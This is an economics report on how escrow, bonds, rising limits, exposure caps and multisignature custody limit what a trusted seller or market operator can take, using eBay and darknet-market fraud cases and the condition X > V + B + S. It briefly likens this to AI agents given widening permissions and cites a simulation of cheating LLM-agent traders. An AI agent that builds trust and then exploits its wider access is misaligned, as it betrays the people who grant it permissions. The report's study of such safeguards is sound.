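# Limiting what a trusted party can take: escrow, bonds, rising limits and exposure caps

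## Balance at risk and the decision to cash in

Most trade between strangers requires one side to go first, as when a buyer pays before the parcel arrives or a bank lends before the borrower repays. That side depends on the other's honesty, which it usually judges by a record of good conduct. A dishonest party can build such a record by behaving well while little is at stake, then betray the trust once it has grown large. Merchants, lenders and market operators therefore use devices that limit what a trusted party can take or penalize taking it. In escrow, a third party holds the payment until delivery. Under multisignature custody, funds move only when a set number of key holders sign. A performance bond is a stake that a defaulter loses. A rising limit lets the sum at stake grow as the record lengthens, while an exposure cap stays fixed regardless of the record. The same problem arises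 with AI agents whose operators widen their permissions in stages.

Stewart Richardson sold ceramic figurines on eBay from 1997 and kept a shop in White Lake, Michigan. Wingfield's *An eBay Merchant Disappears, Failing to Deliver the Goods*, in the Wall Street Journal, gives his record as 6,185 positive ratings, 58 negative and 56 neutral. Between 28 December 2001 and 4 January 2002, Richardson auctioned figurines he did not have, and the winners paid in advance. He then telephoned the second- and third-placed bidders, told them the winner had failed to pay, and collected from them too. On 17 January he told his staff he was going to lunch, drove to Detroit airport and fled the state. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former White Lake Business Owner Sentenced to 74 Months for Internet Scam* (2006), he took over $300,000 from about 198 victims.

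Richardson's customers had not been careless. Moses (2002), in *eBay snafu has customers asking where their miniature mice are*, reported for the Associated Press that one of them sent nearly $4,000 after checking the ratings. The first public warnings appeared on 22 January, eighteen days after the auctions closed, and a buyer from a different auction was still praising Richardson's packaging the next day.

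The *balance at risk* is the most a trusted party could take or destroy at a given moment before anyone could stop it. For Richardson's customers in mid-January, it was the whole $300,000. All of it was *exposure before verification*, meaning money, goods or access handed over before the result can be checked. His *continuation value* weighed against it. This is the present value of what a trusted party expects to gain by staying honest, here the future profits of the shop and the eBay account. *Cash-in defection* is behaving well to gain trust, then betraying it once the balance at risk is large enough. Richardson may have built his record in order to betray it, or turned only that December, but his customers' loss was the same either way. In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Sobel (1985) wrote of an agent who may "cash in on his reputation", and eBay executives told Wingfield of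 other sellers who ran honest auctions for weeks or months and then "cashed in on their track records".

### The condition

Write X for the balance at risk, V for the continuation value, B for any stake the trusted party forfeits by cheating, and S for the punishment it expects from outside the relationship, from courts or police for example. Cashing in pays when

X > V + B + S.

S is an expectation, so it depends on the odds of capture and the delay as well as the sentence. Richardson got 74 months in prison, but the authorities did not catch him until September 2005, some 44 months after he left. Someone who values next month at 95% of this month gives a punishment that far off about a tenth of its weight, even if he is certain it will come.

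Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep its promises if no court enforced them and its managers placed no value on honesty itself. They concluded that the discounted future profit the firm would lose by cheating, V, must exceed the one-time gain. If competition drives prices down to cost, honest trade yields no profit above what the firm could earn elsewhere, so V is zero and every firm cheats, even if all customers hear of the fraud by the next period. Buyers who want honesty therefore have to pay somewhat more than the competitive price.

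A higher price also raises the takings of a firm that cheats, but Klein and Leffler show that a high enough price can still keep firms honest, as long as a cheating firm cannot expand its sales too far in the last round. At an interest rate of 5% per period, such a price exists if cheating does not raise output by more than 20 times the honest level. So even a theory that relies on reputation needs some limit on X. Richardson's last auctions were the largest he had ever held, and he sold some of the items in them more than once.

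The defenses act on different terms. Escrow and multisignature custody lower X because they put part of the money where the seller alone cannot reach it. A bond raises B. A rising limit sets how X changes over time, though a patient cheat may wait for X to rise. An exposure cap sets the maximum value of X. The condition does not include insurance. eBay's policy at the time paid defrauded bidders up to $175 per auction, which helped the victims a little but did not change Richardson's sum.

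### A worked example

Take a seller who holds $40,000 of prepaid orders, earns $3,000 a month from honest trade, and discounts by 0.95 a month. The discount reflects impatience, and also the chance that the business ends for reasons he cannot control. B and S are zero. If he sees no end to the trade,

V = 3,000 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 3,000 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = $57,000.

That exceeds $40,000, so honesty pays. Now let him expect to stop in six months, because he means to retire or thinks the marketplace will close. Only six terms of the sum are left:

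V = 3,000 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ $15,100.

Cashing in now leaves him about $24,900 better off. His record, customers and orders are the same in both cases. He switches from honesty to cheating when just under two years remain, as V falls from about $40,400 with 24 months to go to about $39,500 with 23. Impatience can also make him cheat, even without a deadline. With a discount factor of 0.90 a month and no end date, V is only $27,000, and he cheats at once.

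A bond of $300, roughly what a darknet market might ask of a new seller, raises the right-hand side to $15,400 in the six-month case, which is not enough to change his decision. To keep him honest, the bond would have to be about $24,900. That is more than eight months of his earnings, and a seller who could lock away that much might not need the trade. Escrow works better. If buyers put 80% of the orders into escrow, he can take only $8,000 before delivery, well below $15,100, so staying honest is worth more to him even without a bond. Escrow delays the temptation to cash in until the last two months, since V is about $8,100 with three months to go and $5,600 with two. Even then, he can take only a fifth of the original sum.

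This arithmetic slightly overstates the temptation to cheat, because a seller who ships earns his margin on the $40,000. If the goods cost him three-quarters of their price, cheating gains him $30,000 more than shipping would. X is still the amount the buyers lose, and it is an upper limit on what the seller can gain.

Sellers can also influence X. A dealer called Tony76 became the most popular vendor on Silk Road, the darknet drug market, within three months of opening. Around the time of a large sale planned for 20 April 2012, he began to require advance payment, known on Silk Road as "finalizing early", instead of escrow. He blamed buyers who made false refund claims. O'Neill's *How the Deep Web's biggest 4/20 sale* puts the likely loss at $100,000 or more, with some estimates as high as $250,000. In the terms of the example, Tony76 moved the escrowed 80% back into X, and his customers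 agreed because of his ratings.

V also needs a correction, because a cheat who can return under another name loses much less than his whole future income. Klein and Leffler assumed this could not happen. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, measured the cost of losing a name in a market where traders are anonymous. In March 2015 Evolution, one of the two dominant darknet markets, shut down without warning, and its administrators took about $34 million of users' bitcoin. Many of its sellers moved to the other market, Agora, where they had to open new accounts with blank ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert identified these sellers on Agora by their public encryption keys. The sellers' prices fell by up to 9% on average and recovered after 12 to 13 weeks, and the average seller lost $4,800 in revenue. An established good seller who had to keep selling at a newcomer's rating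 would forgo $1,650 a week.

These sellers had lost their ratings because of the market's fraud, not their own, so the figures show the cost of starting again rather than what happens to known cheats. But an anonymous cheat starts again in much the same way. If the seller in the example could start again for $4,800, that figure would replace V, and even the $8,000 left outside escrow would be worth stealing.

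### What a record can and cannot tell

A record separates two kinds of seller only if they behave differently while it accumulates. Suppose that of 100 new sellers, 90 are honest, eight cheat on impulse half the time, and two are patient cheats who will ship every order until a large one comes. An impulsive cheat has about one chance in a thousand of a clean record after ten sales, so nearly all of the eight will have been exposed by then. The two patient cheats remain, and they now make up 2.2% of the sellers with clean records, up from 2% of all sellers at the start. Another six thousand clean sales would not change that share, because the patient cheats ship those orders too, but they would increase the size of the orders that buyers are willing to prepay.

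*Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021) gives reason to doubt that a long record becomes a reliable sign even when sellers are merely self-interested. In its model, a seller meets an endless line of buyers, each of whom buys at most once and can see every past outcome. All sellers gain by cheating the current buyer. They differ only in how much honest effort costs them, which buyers cannot observe.

Suppose, for example, that good service is worth 1 to the buyer and bad service is worth −3, so he buys only if he thinks the chance of good service is at least three in four. Any seller earns 1 from a sale with bad service. From a sale with good service, a low-cost seller earns 0.8 and a high-cost seller earns 0.4. If buyers knew that they faced the high-cost seller, she could average no more than 0.4 per period. If they cannot tell the two apart and she is patient, she averages about 0.52 in her best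 equilibrium, though Pei does not predict that she always attains this. In that equilibrium she imitates the low-cost type, uses up some of her reputation by giving bad service when it suits her, and then rebuilds it.

### Ways to exploit a reputation score

Marketplaces usually compress the record into a score, which has weaknesses of its own. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) lists several, most of which correspond to a term in the condition.

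Reputation lag is the delay between a fraud and the first complaint, during which a seller can keep cheating buyers while his score is intact. In Richardson's case it lasted at least eighteen days. Value imbalance arises when a score counts a $5 sale and a $5,000 sale alike, so a seller can build trust with cheap sales and then cheat on an expensive one. Both let X grow large relative to what the seller put into building his reputation. Re-entry, or returning under a new account, reduces how much of V a cheating seller loses. In the exit problem, which Kerr and Cohen call extremely difficult to combat, the seller is leaving anyway and has no V to lose. The initial window problem affects buyers who rely only on their own experience, because they are exposed until they find sellers they can trust.

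Kerr and Cohen also describe a tactic they had not seen in the literature, which they call proliferation. A seller offers the same product through many accounts. If the seller opens nine accounts and has one honest rival, a buyer who picks at random among accounts with equal scores will choose one of the seller's nine times in ten. The seller can profit from this without cheating anyone. If he does cheat, the false offers also keep buyers from discovering the honest rival and returning to him.

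Kerr and Cohen then tested the tactics in a simulated market with 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 who cheated at random half the time, and 250 who followed the tactic under test. Buyers learned whether a seller had cheated them 14 days after the sale. Each of five published trust systems guided the buyers' choices in turn. The design by Tran and Cohen uses only a buyer's own experience, while the Beta system, TRAVOS and the design by Yu and Singh can also use other buyers' reports. Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own earlier design, requires a seller to tie up units of trust in proportion to the price of each sale and forfeit them if he cheats. The table gives the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's over the second half of a 1,000-day run, so a figure above 100% means that cheating was more profitable.

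| Tactic | Lowest of the five systems | Highest of the five systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 0% (Basic Trunits) | 122% (Tran and Cohen) |
| Honest for 45 days, cheating for 15, then a new account | 59% (Beta) | 270% (Yu and Singh) |
| Value imbalance | 35% (Basic Trunits) | 225% (TRAVOS) |
| Re-entry with no honest phase | 229% (Beta) | 5,573% (Tran and Cohen) |
| Proliferation | 307% (Beta) | 521% (Basic Trunits) |
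| All of the planned cheating tactics at once, without proliferation | 288% (Beta) | 6,765% (Tran and Cohen) |

Four of the five systems made honesty more profitable than random cheating, the kind that designers usually test against. Every system failed at several points against sellers who planned their cheating, even though some conditions of the test favored the systems. The cheats did not know which system they faced, and Kerr and Cohen had set the lengths of the honest and dishonest spells arbitrarily instead of optimizing them. The buyers also always reported truthfully, which real buyers do not. But two-thirds of the sellers were cheats of one sort or another, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much fraud a real marketplace would suffer.

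In the value-imbalance row, the cheat earned more than double an honest seller's profit under TRAVOS, a sophisticated way of estimating honesty from past sales. Under Basic Trunits he earned only about a third of an honest seller's profit, because he had to stake more on a bigger sale. The weakness of Basic Trunits was that it gave every newcomer free units, which a cheat could use up and then collect again under another name.

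A designer also cannot rely on the trust score to correct itself after someone cheats. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a cheat who alternates honest and dishonest trades can choose a cycle that exploits four kinds of trust model indefinitely. A fifth model, AER, resists any single fixed cycle.

Real fraudsters had found several of these tricks on their own. Chau, Pandit and Faloutsos (2006) studied publicized frauds and data from a large auction site in *Detecting Fraudulent Personalities in Networks of Online Auctioneers*. Culprits typically sold cheap items to real customers and pretended to sell expensive ones to other accounts they controlled, often in a burst on a single day. Some also kept a second set of accounts as accomplices, which traded honestly with the public and used their good standing to build up the reputations of the accounts that would commit the fraud. When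 the site closed the fraudulent accounts, the accomplices remained and could do the same for the next one, which made re-entry even easier.

### Betrayal, incompetence and bad luck

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) provides the best-known evidence on how often sellers with a decent record cash in. It uses a panel of eBay sellers' feedback histories to compare each seller's last stretch of trading with the lifetime record. Just before they left, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. The lower a seller's reputation, the more likely he was to leave. Departures were common. Of the 819 sellers in the original sample, 152 had made no transaction in the previous 45 days, another 61 had bought something but sold nothing, and the feedback records of 104 more could no longer be found.

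Sellers who planned to cash in would produce this pattern, but so would sellers whose business failed unexpectedly. A seller who falls ill or loses a supplier may serve customers badly for a month, collect complaints and then give up. The complaints would come before the exit, just as they would if he had planned to leave and stopped shipping. The feedback record alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so the finding is better evidence that a seller's last weeks are dangerous for buyers than that sellers plan to cheat before they leave.

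The explanations can also combine. Cabral and Hortacsu found that a seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a decline of 8%, and that later negatives arrived 25% faster than the first, though each did much less damage. If the seller in the worked example has no planned end date, and such a decline continues and reduces his earnings in proportion to his sales, his continuation value falls from $57,000 to about $5,900. That is now less than the $40,000 he holds in prepaid orders, so a negative rating for a lost shipment that was nobody's fault can give a previously reliable seller a reason to keep the money and not send the goods.

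The condition X > V + B + S describes a seller's decision to cash in, so it doesn't cover accidents such as a warehouse fire. Continuation value, bonds and punishment can't prevent a fire. A forfeited bond can cover part of the buyers' loss if the money goes to them, but an operator who seizes the bond for every missing parcel will make honest sellers pay for parcels lost in the post. Escrow and caps limit losses whatever the cause. For example, a buyer whose money is still in escrow gets it back whether the seller is dishonest, incompetent or bankrupt.

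A clean record is also much more useful for ruling out muddlers than patient cheats. A seller who botches one order in twenty has less than a 1% chance of completing a hundred orders without a mistake, and wanting to look competent doesn't improve his odds. A patient cheat can easily complete all hundred correctly.

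## Payment held in escrow until delivery

With escrow, a buyer doesn't have to judge the seller's motives. Witkowski, Seuken and Parkes proposed it in *Incentive-Compatible Escrow Mechanisms* (2011) as a way to deal with sellers who cheat and return under a new identity, or who cheat just before leaving the market. A seller who can't reach the money until the goods arrive gains nothing by disappearing, even if he expects nothing from future sales.

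### The steps of a sale

Silk Road required its users to trade through escrow and threatened to expel those who did not. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) describes the procedure. The buyer paid the market instead of the seller, and the market held the bitcoin. The seller mailed the drugs and marked the order as shipped, and the site then erased the delivery address. When the parcel arrived, the buyer "finalized" the order, telling the market to pay the seller, and left feedback. If the buyer forgot to finalize, the market paid the seller automatically after a set time. The operators ruled on disputes and took a commission. From January 2012, the rate was 10% on the first $50 of a sale and fell to 1.5% on anything above $1,000.

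*Hope or Hype* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2004) describes much the same steps at escrow companies that served legal auction sites. A buyer who found the goods unsatisfactory sent them back and got her money back, so a customer who was defrauded lost only the escrow fee.

*Escrows are optics* (2021) describes the procedure in its simplest form. The buyer puts the price into a vault, and the seller checks that it is there. The money can go only to the seller, and only when the buyer releases it, so a seller who doesn't ship gets nothing. Once the buyer has the goods, she can't take the money back, so she gains nothing by refusing to release it. But she loses nothing either, and she could hold out until the seller agrees to return part of the price. If the post loses the parcel, her money stays in the vault for good. Real markets add a deadline and an arbiter to deal with these problems.

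The deadline protects the seller from a buyer who forgets or stalls, because the buyer's silence then counts as acceptance. But a dishonest seller can exploit it. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) points out that once the time runs out, the seller can take the money without anyone's agreement. If he persuades the buyer to wait another week for a "delayed" parcel, he may never need to send one. A longer deadline makes this harder but ties up more of an honest seller's money. A seller who makes $10,000 of sales a month and waits three weeks for each payment has about $7,000 in escrow at any time.

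The arbiter can send the money back to the buyer. This solves the problem of the lost parcel but gives buyers a reason to lie about lost parcels.

### The risks that move to the seller

With escrow, the seller hands over the goods before he is paid. Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023), in *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs*, point out that the market itself bears none of the risk, unlike a guarantor who pays if the seller defaults.

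They also list the risks a darknet seller faces while he waits for payment. Bitcoin may lose value, as it did in 2011, when by Christin's figures the price fell from $31.90 in June to about $2.50 in late October. Police may seize the market's funds, or its administrators may steal them. The buyer may refuse to release the payment because he dislikes the drugs, whose quality the seller may be unable to test.

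Some buyers also make false claims. Suppose a seller charges $100 for goods that cost him $75. A customer who falsely reports an empty box and wins a refund costs him $75, the profit on three good sales. If 5% of his customers do this, his average profit per order falls from $25 to $20. He may be able to raise his price to make up for it, but then honest customers bear the cost of the false claims.

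The arbiter did not see the buyer open the box, and a tracking number can show that a parcel reached an address but not what was in it. Always believing buyers encourages false claims, while sellers who are always believed can safely send empty boxes. Splitting the money gives $50 of the $100 to whichever party is lying. The arbiter can do better by checking how often each party has been in disputes, but that means relying on a record again.

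An arbiter on a large site also has little time for each case. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) cites a study by Nosko and Tadelis of 44 million eBay sales in the United States in October 2011. Buyers disputed 1% of them, or about 440,000 in a month. Under the rules in eBay's *Seller protections*, a seller who thinks a buyer has misstated the reason for a return can ask eBay to rule. If eBay finds for the buyer, the seller gets a defect on his record, so an honest seller with weak evidence may prefer to accept the loss. eBay also tries to identify abusive buyers, and it blocks their return requests and suspends some of them.

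Escrow protects the buyer only against faults she can find before the deadline for releasing the payment. When a camera arrives, she can check that it turns on, but she may not discover a forged autograph or a failing battery for months. A dishonest seller can cheat in ways she is unlikely to notice before he is paid.

### Escrow and sales on AlphaBay

The largest test of whether buyers want this protection comes from AlphaBay, a darknet market. Andrei and colleagues studied 466,714 transactions there between March 2015 and January 2017, on 30,459 listings by 2,566 sellers of eight kinds of illegal drug. About 80% of the listings used escrow, and the rest required advance payment. The seller chose the method, so a buyer who wanted the other one had to find another listing, sometimes from the same seller.

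Sellers with a loyal following can insist on advance payment and would sell more in any case, which would bias a simple comparison of escrowed and advance-payment listings. Andrei and colleagues therefore used seller and date fixed effects to compare listings the same seller posted at about the same time. They also adjusted for the drug, its origin and destination, the quantity, and the seller's reviews and repeat customers up to that point. Escrowed listings sold about 5.4 fewer items each. This figure comes from an estimated drop of roughly 22%, so it fits a listing that would sell about 23 items on advance payment, whereas the average listing sold 15.

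The loss shrank as the value of the purchase rose, and above roughly $1,100 escrow increased sales. Heroin and drugs from Australia and the United Kingdom were exceptions. Large purchases were a small share of the trade but brought in 44% of AlphaBay's revenue, about $108 million. The value imbalance in ratings gave buyers good reason to be more careful with them.

Escrow reduced sales more for sellers with many positive reviews. Combining the coefficients that Andrei and colleagues report gives a rough order size above which escrow helps sales. It is about $340 for a seller with no reviews, about $1,300 with 50 positive reviews and no negative ones, and about $2,800 with 500. So buyers will place larger orders without protection when the seller has a better record.

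All of these figures measure sales. Andrei and colleagues did not count the parcels that never came, so they could not say how much fraud escrow prevented. Their results show how many sales sellers lost by using escrow and when buyers wanted it, but the sales figures could have been the same even if escrow had stopped every theft on AlphaBay. The fixed effects also don't rule out that sellers reserved advance payment for their most popular products, which would sell more for reasons unrelated to escrow.

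### Price or trust

Andrei and colleagues considered two explanations for the lost sales. The first was that sellers might charge more for escrowed goods to make up for the delay and the risk. Among listings by the same seller in the same month, escrowed drugs cost $1.08 more per gram. After adjusting for the characteristics of the listing, the gap fell to $0.34 and was no longer statistically significant. Controlling for price also hardly changed the estimated effect of escrow on sales, so price probably explains little of the loss.

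Andrei and colleagues put more weight on the idea that escrow crowds out trust. Darknet drug buyers and sellers rely heavily on mutual good faith, and a formal safeguard may undermine it. After paying in advance, buyers wrote warmer reviews and were about 0.3 percentage points more likely to use the word "trust" or a synonym. But customers who already trust a seller are the most willing to pay him in advance, and they would write warmer reviews anyway. On Silk Road, buyers who finalized early left their feedback before the parcel arrived. If AlphaBay's buyers did the same, many had nothing to complain about yet. Andrei and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

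*Efficiency in the trust game* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2007) tested for crowding out in the laboratory with 288 subjects, mostly students. The paper uses "escrow" for a stake of the trusted party's own money, which this report calls a performance bond. An investor could keep 2 points or pass them to an allocator, which increased them to 8. The allocator could split the 8 points equally or keep them all and forfeit his stake. With a stake of 6, keeping everything left him with 2 points, fewer than the 4 he got by splitting. With a stake of 3, it left him with 5, more than he got by splitting. Subjects played five rounds without stakes, then ten rounds under one of the versions in the table, each with a new partner.

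| Stake | Investors who invested | Allocators who then split |
|---|---|---|
| None available | 40% | 41% |
| 3, chosen by the allocator when it was the most he could stake | 59% | 39% |
| 3, imposed when it was the highest possible | 59% | 43% |
| 6, chosen by the allocator | 92% | 97% |
| 6, imposed | 100% | 95% |

The stake of 6 worked almost perfectly, whether or not the allocator had chosen it. The stake of 3 persuaded more people to invest but made allocators barely more honest. Investors needed a 50% chance of a split to break even, so the small stake mainly led more people to make investments that lost money on average. Bracht and Feltovich found only limited signs of crowding out, in which a weak stake makes behavior worse than no stake would, and these were mostly in the early rounds.

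They also describe an experiment by Andreoni that comes closer to escrow, because the investor could cancel the deal after seeing what the other side had done. Trust and honesty were highest when the trusted party gave a binding guarantee of this kind, and lowest when he could have given one but chose not to. On AlphaBay, by contrast, buyers favored listings whose sellers had declined to offer escrow, probably because they could look up a seller's ratings, while the subjects of such experiments know little about their partners. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated trade between AI agents and also found more genuine, high-quality goods when its designers added a warrant enforced through escrow to a reputation system.

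### Exemptions for trusted sellers

Silk Road discouraged advance payment but let a seller ask for it once he had completed more than 35 sales and been active for over a month. A patient cheat loses nothing by meeting this condition, because he earns his usual profit on each sale. If he makes a $25 profit on each sale, he has earned $900 after 36 honest sales and can then ask for advance payment on orders of any size.

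Other markets had similar exemptions. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) mentions sellers on Agora who required their customers to finalize early. AlphaBay does not seem to have required any track record. Andrei and colleagues found that the earliest sale outside escrow came from a seller who had been on the site for nine days and had completed no transactions.

Sellers used this freedom less than the rules allowed. On AlphaBay, an additional 305 sales to repeat customers was associated with a drop of one percentage point in the chance that a seller would use escrow, as was an additional 100 days on the site. The number of positive reviews made no clear difference. The first repeat customers mattered more than later ones, and the estimates imply a drop of about six points between a seller with no repeat sales and one with 300. Even that is small on a market where four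 in five listings used escrow. Almost three-quarters of the variation in payment method was between sellers, which suggests that most of them mostly kept to one method.

Christin found "finalize early" or a variant of it in 20,884 of 184,804 Silk Road reviews. Of those, 342 (1.6%) gave a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5, compared with 1.4% of all reviews. Christin concluded that established sellers did not seem to abuse the privilege of early payment. The reviews are weak evidence for this, since buyers left them before delivery and not all buyers would have gone back to change them. The small average difference is also limited comfort to buyers, because one popular seller can take a great deal of money.

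Christin's price data also include a likely betrayal, and the timing suggests the seller was Tony76. The seller of one of the site's five best-selling items cut its price by 20% just before the April 2012 sale, a much steeper discount than the others offered, and left the market within days. Moeller, Munksgaard and Demant (2017) write in *Flow My FE the Vendor Said*, a study of theft and fraud on darknet markets, that malicious sellers regularly cheat buyers.

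Exempting trusted sellers from escrow leaves their customers unprotected once the amount at risk has grown. A market could instead exempt small orders and keep escrow for large ones, whoever the seller is. Judging by AlphaBay, where buyers avoided escrow on small purchases and sought it on large ones, most buyers would welcome this. The limit on exempt orders would have to apply to the total of a seller's undelivered prepaid orders, because otherwise a seller could collect $40,000 in payments of $50.

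### Fees and refunds in legal markets

Traders in legal markets can go to court or dispute a card payment, so escrow is less useful to them. In a 2001 survey that Hu and colleagues cite, only 6% of online auction buyers had ever paid through an escrow service. Hu and colleagues modeled when the escrow fee is worth paying, assuming that some traders are honest, others cheat whenever they can, and nobody knows which kind they are dealing with.

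Suppose an item costs $100 and is worth $120 to the buyer, and one seller in a hundred is a cheat. Without escrow, the buyer has a 1% chance of losing goods worth $120, or $1.20 on average, so she will pay an escrow fee of up to $1.20 even if she bears all of it. Some traders will accept a higher fee because they hope to share it with the other side. If p is the proportion of cheats, nobody uses escrow once the fee exceeds 2p/(1 + p) of the price, which is about 2% here.

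Escrow.com, the main provider at the time, charged 3% on sales of up to $5,000 paid by check or money order. By this formula, no one would pay that fee unless more than 1.5% of traders were cheats. Hu and colleagues used industry estimates that put the fraud rate between 0.01% and 0.1%. On those figures, the buyers who ignored escrow were making a sensible choice.

Hu and colleagues then calculated that, with an average fraud risk of 0.36%, an escrow provider without competitors would profit most by charging a fee of 1.15%. At that fee, escrow covered 18.5% of trades, which made up 39.5% of the total value. Buyers on AlphaBay also wanted escrow for expensive purchases, but Hu and colleagues partly built this pattern into their model by letting the risk of fraud rise with the purchase price. They also left out honest mistakes and misdescribed goods. Escrow would help with some of these, but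 they would also lead to disputes and wrong rulings, which make escrow less valuable.

eBay chose to guarantee refunds instead. The seller doesn't have to wait for the buyer to confirm delivery, and eBay refunds the buyer if the item doesn't arrive or doesn't match its description. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, estimated that adding this protection raised total welfare in the marketplace by 2.9%. Sellers improved their quality, and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. Sellers with eBay's reputation badge could no longer charge as large a premium, presumably because buyers had less need of the badge.

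Protection of this kind can also backfire. Cai, Jin, Liu and Zhou (2013) studied the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese equivalent of eBay, and found that stronger buyer protection led to less favorable evaluations. In their model, protection makes buyers more trusting, which attracts dishonest sellers and encourages more cheating. Cheating stops being profitable if the platform can recover the refund from the seller, but if the platform pays from its own funds, the cheat keeps what he took and buyers have less reason to be careful. When a seller empties his account and disappears before the complaints arrive, the platform has to pay the refunds itself, whereas under escrow he would never have received the money.

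### Assets the work requires

Escrow works when the customer can hold back the payment until she has checked the result. But many jobs also require her to hand over something valuable at the start. Suppose she takes a $5,000 diamond to a jeweler to be reset in a ring for $80. She can put the $80 in escrow and release it when she has the ring back, but the jeweler can disappear with the diamond, so the balance at risk is still $5,000.

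The same is true of a builder with the keys to a house or a bookkeeper who can make payments from the firm's account. An investment manager might agree to wait a year for a $10,000 fee while holding $1 million of a client's money. In each case the fee is a small part of what the trusted party could take. Putting the diamond itself in escrow would keep it safe, but then the jeweler couldn't reset it.

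## Custody that needs several signatures

Escrow protects the buyer from the seller, but whoever holds the money may steal it. The operators of a darknet market hold the payments for every undelivered order, plus whatever users keep in their accounts on the site, so they could steal a large sum even though each customer risks only the price of an order.

Abacus was the largest Western darknet market that accepted Bitcoin when it went offline in July 2025. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, puts its sales in June, its busiest month, at $6.3 million in *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* (2025). *A qualitative mapping of Darkweb marketplaces* (Georgoulias, Pedersen and colleagues, 2021) found that most markets charged commissions of 3% to 6%. If Abacus charged 5% and orders spent two weeks in escrow, its operators would have held about $3.15 million while earning $315,000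 a month. Stealing the escrow would have given them ten months' commission at once. With the discount factor of 0.95 a month from the earlier example, and ignoring punishment, theft would be more profitable than continuing if they expected the market to last another 14 months or less.

Growth raises commission along with the escrowed money, so it doesn't change this result by itself. But growth also attracts the police, which shortens the time the operators expect to stay in business. On 16 June police seized a rival market, Archetyp, and many of its users moved to Abacus. By late June, users were reporting that they could not withdraw their money. The administrator, known as Vito, blamed the rush of new users and an attack on the site. Most users remained skeptical, and average deposits fell from $230,000 a day to $13,000. After a 94% fall in deposits, a market has little future commission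 to protect, so a rumor of theft can make theft worthwhile. TRM Labs judged that the operators had probably run off with the money, but it did not rule out a covert police seizure and gave no figure for the loss.

### Thefts by market operators

*Dark Ending* (Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro, 2023) classified the closures of 21 major English-language markets between 2019 and 2022. The operators of ten disappeared with users' money, six markets closed voluntarily, and police shut down the other five. The operators of Empire, the largest market of 2020, took about $30 million. Even a voluntary closure could cost users money. White House Market announced its retirement on 1 October 2021 and shut down eleven days later, and many users complained that they never got their coins back.

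Operators can also increase the balance at risk before they leave. Cartel Marketplace vanished in December 2021, and one seller claimed that its operators had secretly cut prices and changed stock figures. If so, they drew more orders into escrow just before they left, much as Tony76 did with his April sale.

The losses from some of the best-known thefts are uncertain. *Updating Escrow* (Horton-Eddison, 2017) reports a $40 million loss at Sheep in November 2013. Sheep's operators said that a seller had robbed the site, but Motherboard noted that nobody could tell whether this was true. *Updating Escrow* also gives $3.6 million for the theft of users' escrowed bitcoin from Silk Road 2.0 in February 2014. But *Hard Interventions and Innovation in Crypto-Drug Markets* (Horton-Eddison and Di Cristofaro, 2017) gives the same amount for what users lost when the FBI seized the original Silk Road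 in October 2013, so the figure may not belong to the later theft.

Estimates of how much Evolution's operators took in 2015 differ by a factor of almost three. Horton-Eddison gives $12 million, while Eschenbaum and Liebert give about 130,000 bitcoins, worth $34 million. At the time, Motherboard valued 50 bitcoins at roughly $14,000. At that price, $12 million would be about 43,000 bitcoins, so the two estimates differ in how many coins the operators took. Georgoulias and colleagues also list Wall Street Market, which collapsed in 2019, as an exit scam. U.S. prosecutors estimated that its operators took about $11 million.

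### Two keys out of three

Multisignature custody lets a market settle disputes without holding the money. *Escrow protocols for cryptocurrencies* (Goldfeder, Bonneau and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual arrangement. The buyer, the seller and the market each create a private key for signing, which they keep secret, and a matching public key, which they share. The three public keys and a rule requiring two signatures together define a Bitcoin address. The buyer sends the price to this address, and the seller checks on the public ledger that the money has arrived before shipping. When the parcel comes, the buyer and seller both sign a transaction paying the seller, and the market signs only if they disagree.

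No key holder can release the money alone or block a payment that the other two sign. The table shows what each pair can do.

| Who signs | Honest use | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller | Pay the seller or refund the buyer, even if the market has vanished | Leave the market without its commission |
| Seller and market | Pay a seller whose customer has the goods but refuses to sign | Take the money for goods the seller never sent |
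| Buyer and market | Refund a buyer whose parcel never came | Take back the money for goods that arrived |

Goldfeder and colleagues explain why no design can prevent the last two abuses. To settle disputes, a mediator must be able to award the money to one party over the other's objection. A mediator who conspires with one of the parties, or secretly is one, can therefore start a dispute and rule in his own favor.

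Even so, requiring several signatures greatly reduces how much the operators can take. In the Abacus example, they could have taken the whole $3.15 million from central escrow. If every order had used two-of-three custody, and the operators had secretly run seller accounts that made 2% of the sales, they could have taken $63,000 through those accounts, one-fifth of a month's commission.

The operators might also try to recruit real sellers. On a $100 order for goods that cost the seller $75, he earns at most $25 by shipping. If he keeps the goods and the market signs the payment over to him, he and the operators can split the $100 evenly. A seller who was about to retire might agree. But to take every payment in the market this way, the operators would have to make the offer to hundreds of sellers, and any of them could publish it.

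A market can also refuse to settle a dispute until someone pays it a bribe. To discourage this, Goldfeder and colleagues suggest that the market add a bond equal to the buyer's payment. Anyone who moves the payment or the bond has to publish a secret number, which the buyer and seller share and keep from the market during a dispute. The market therefore cannot recover its bond until it has signed for a winner, who publishes the number when taking the payment. At Abacus's scale, this would have required the operators to lock up $3.15 million of their own money.

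Goldfeder and colleagues also propose a panel of mediators. The buyer and the seller each choose the same number, and together they choose one more. The money moves if the buyer and seller both sign, or if one of them signs along with a majority of the panel. A corrupt panel of five still needs the buyer or seller to help it steal. If any four of the seven keys were enough, the panel could take the money by itself.

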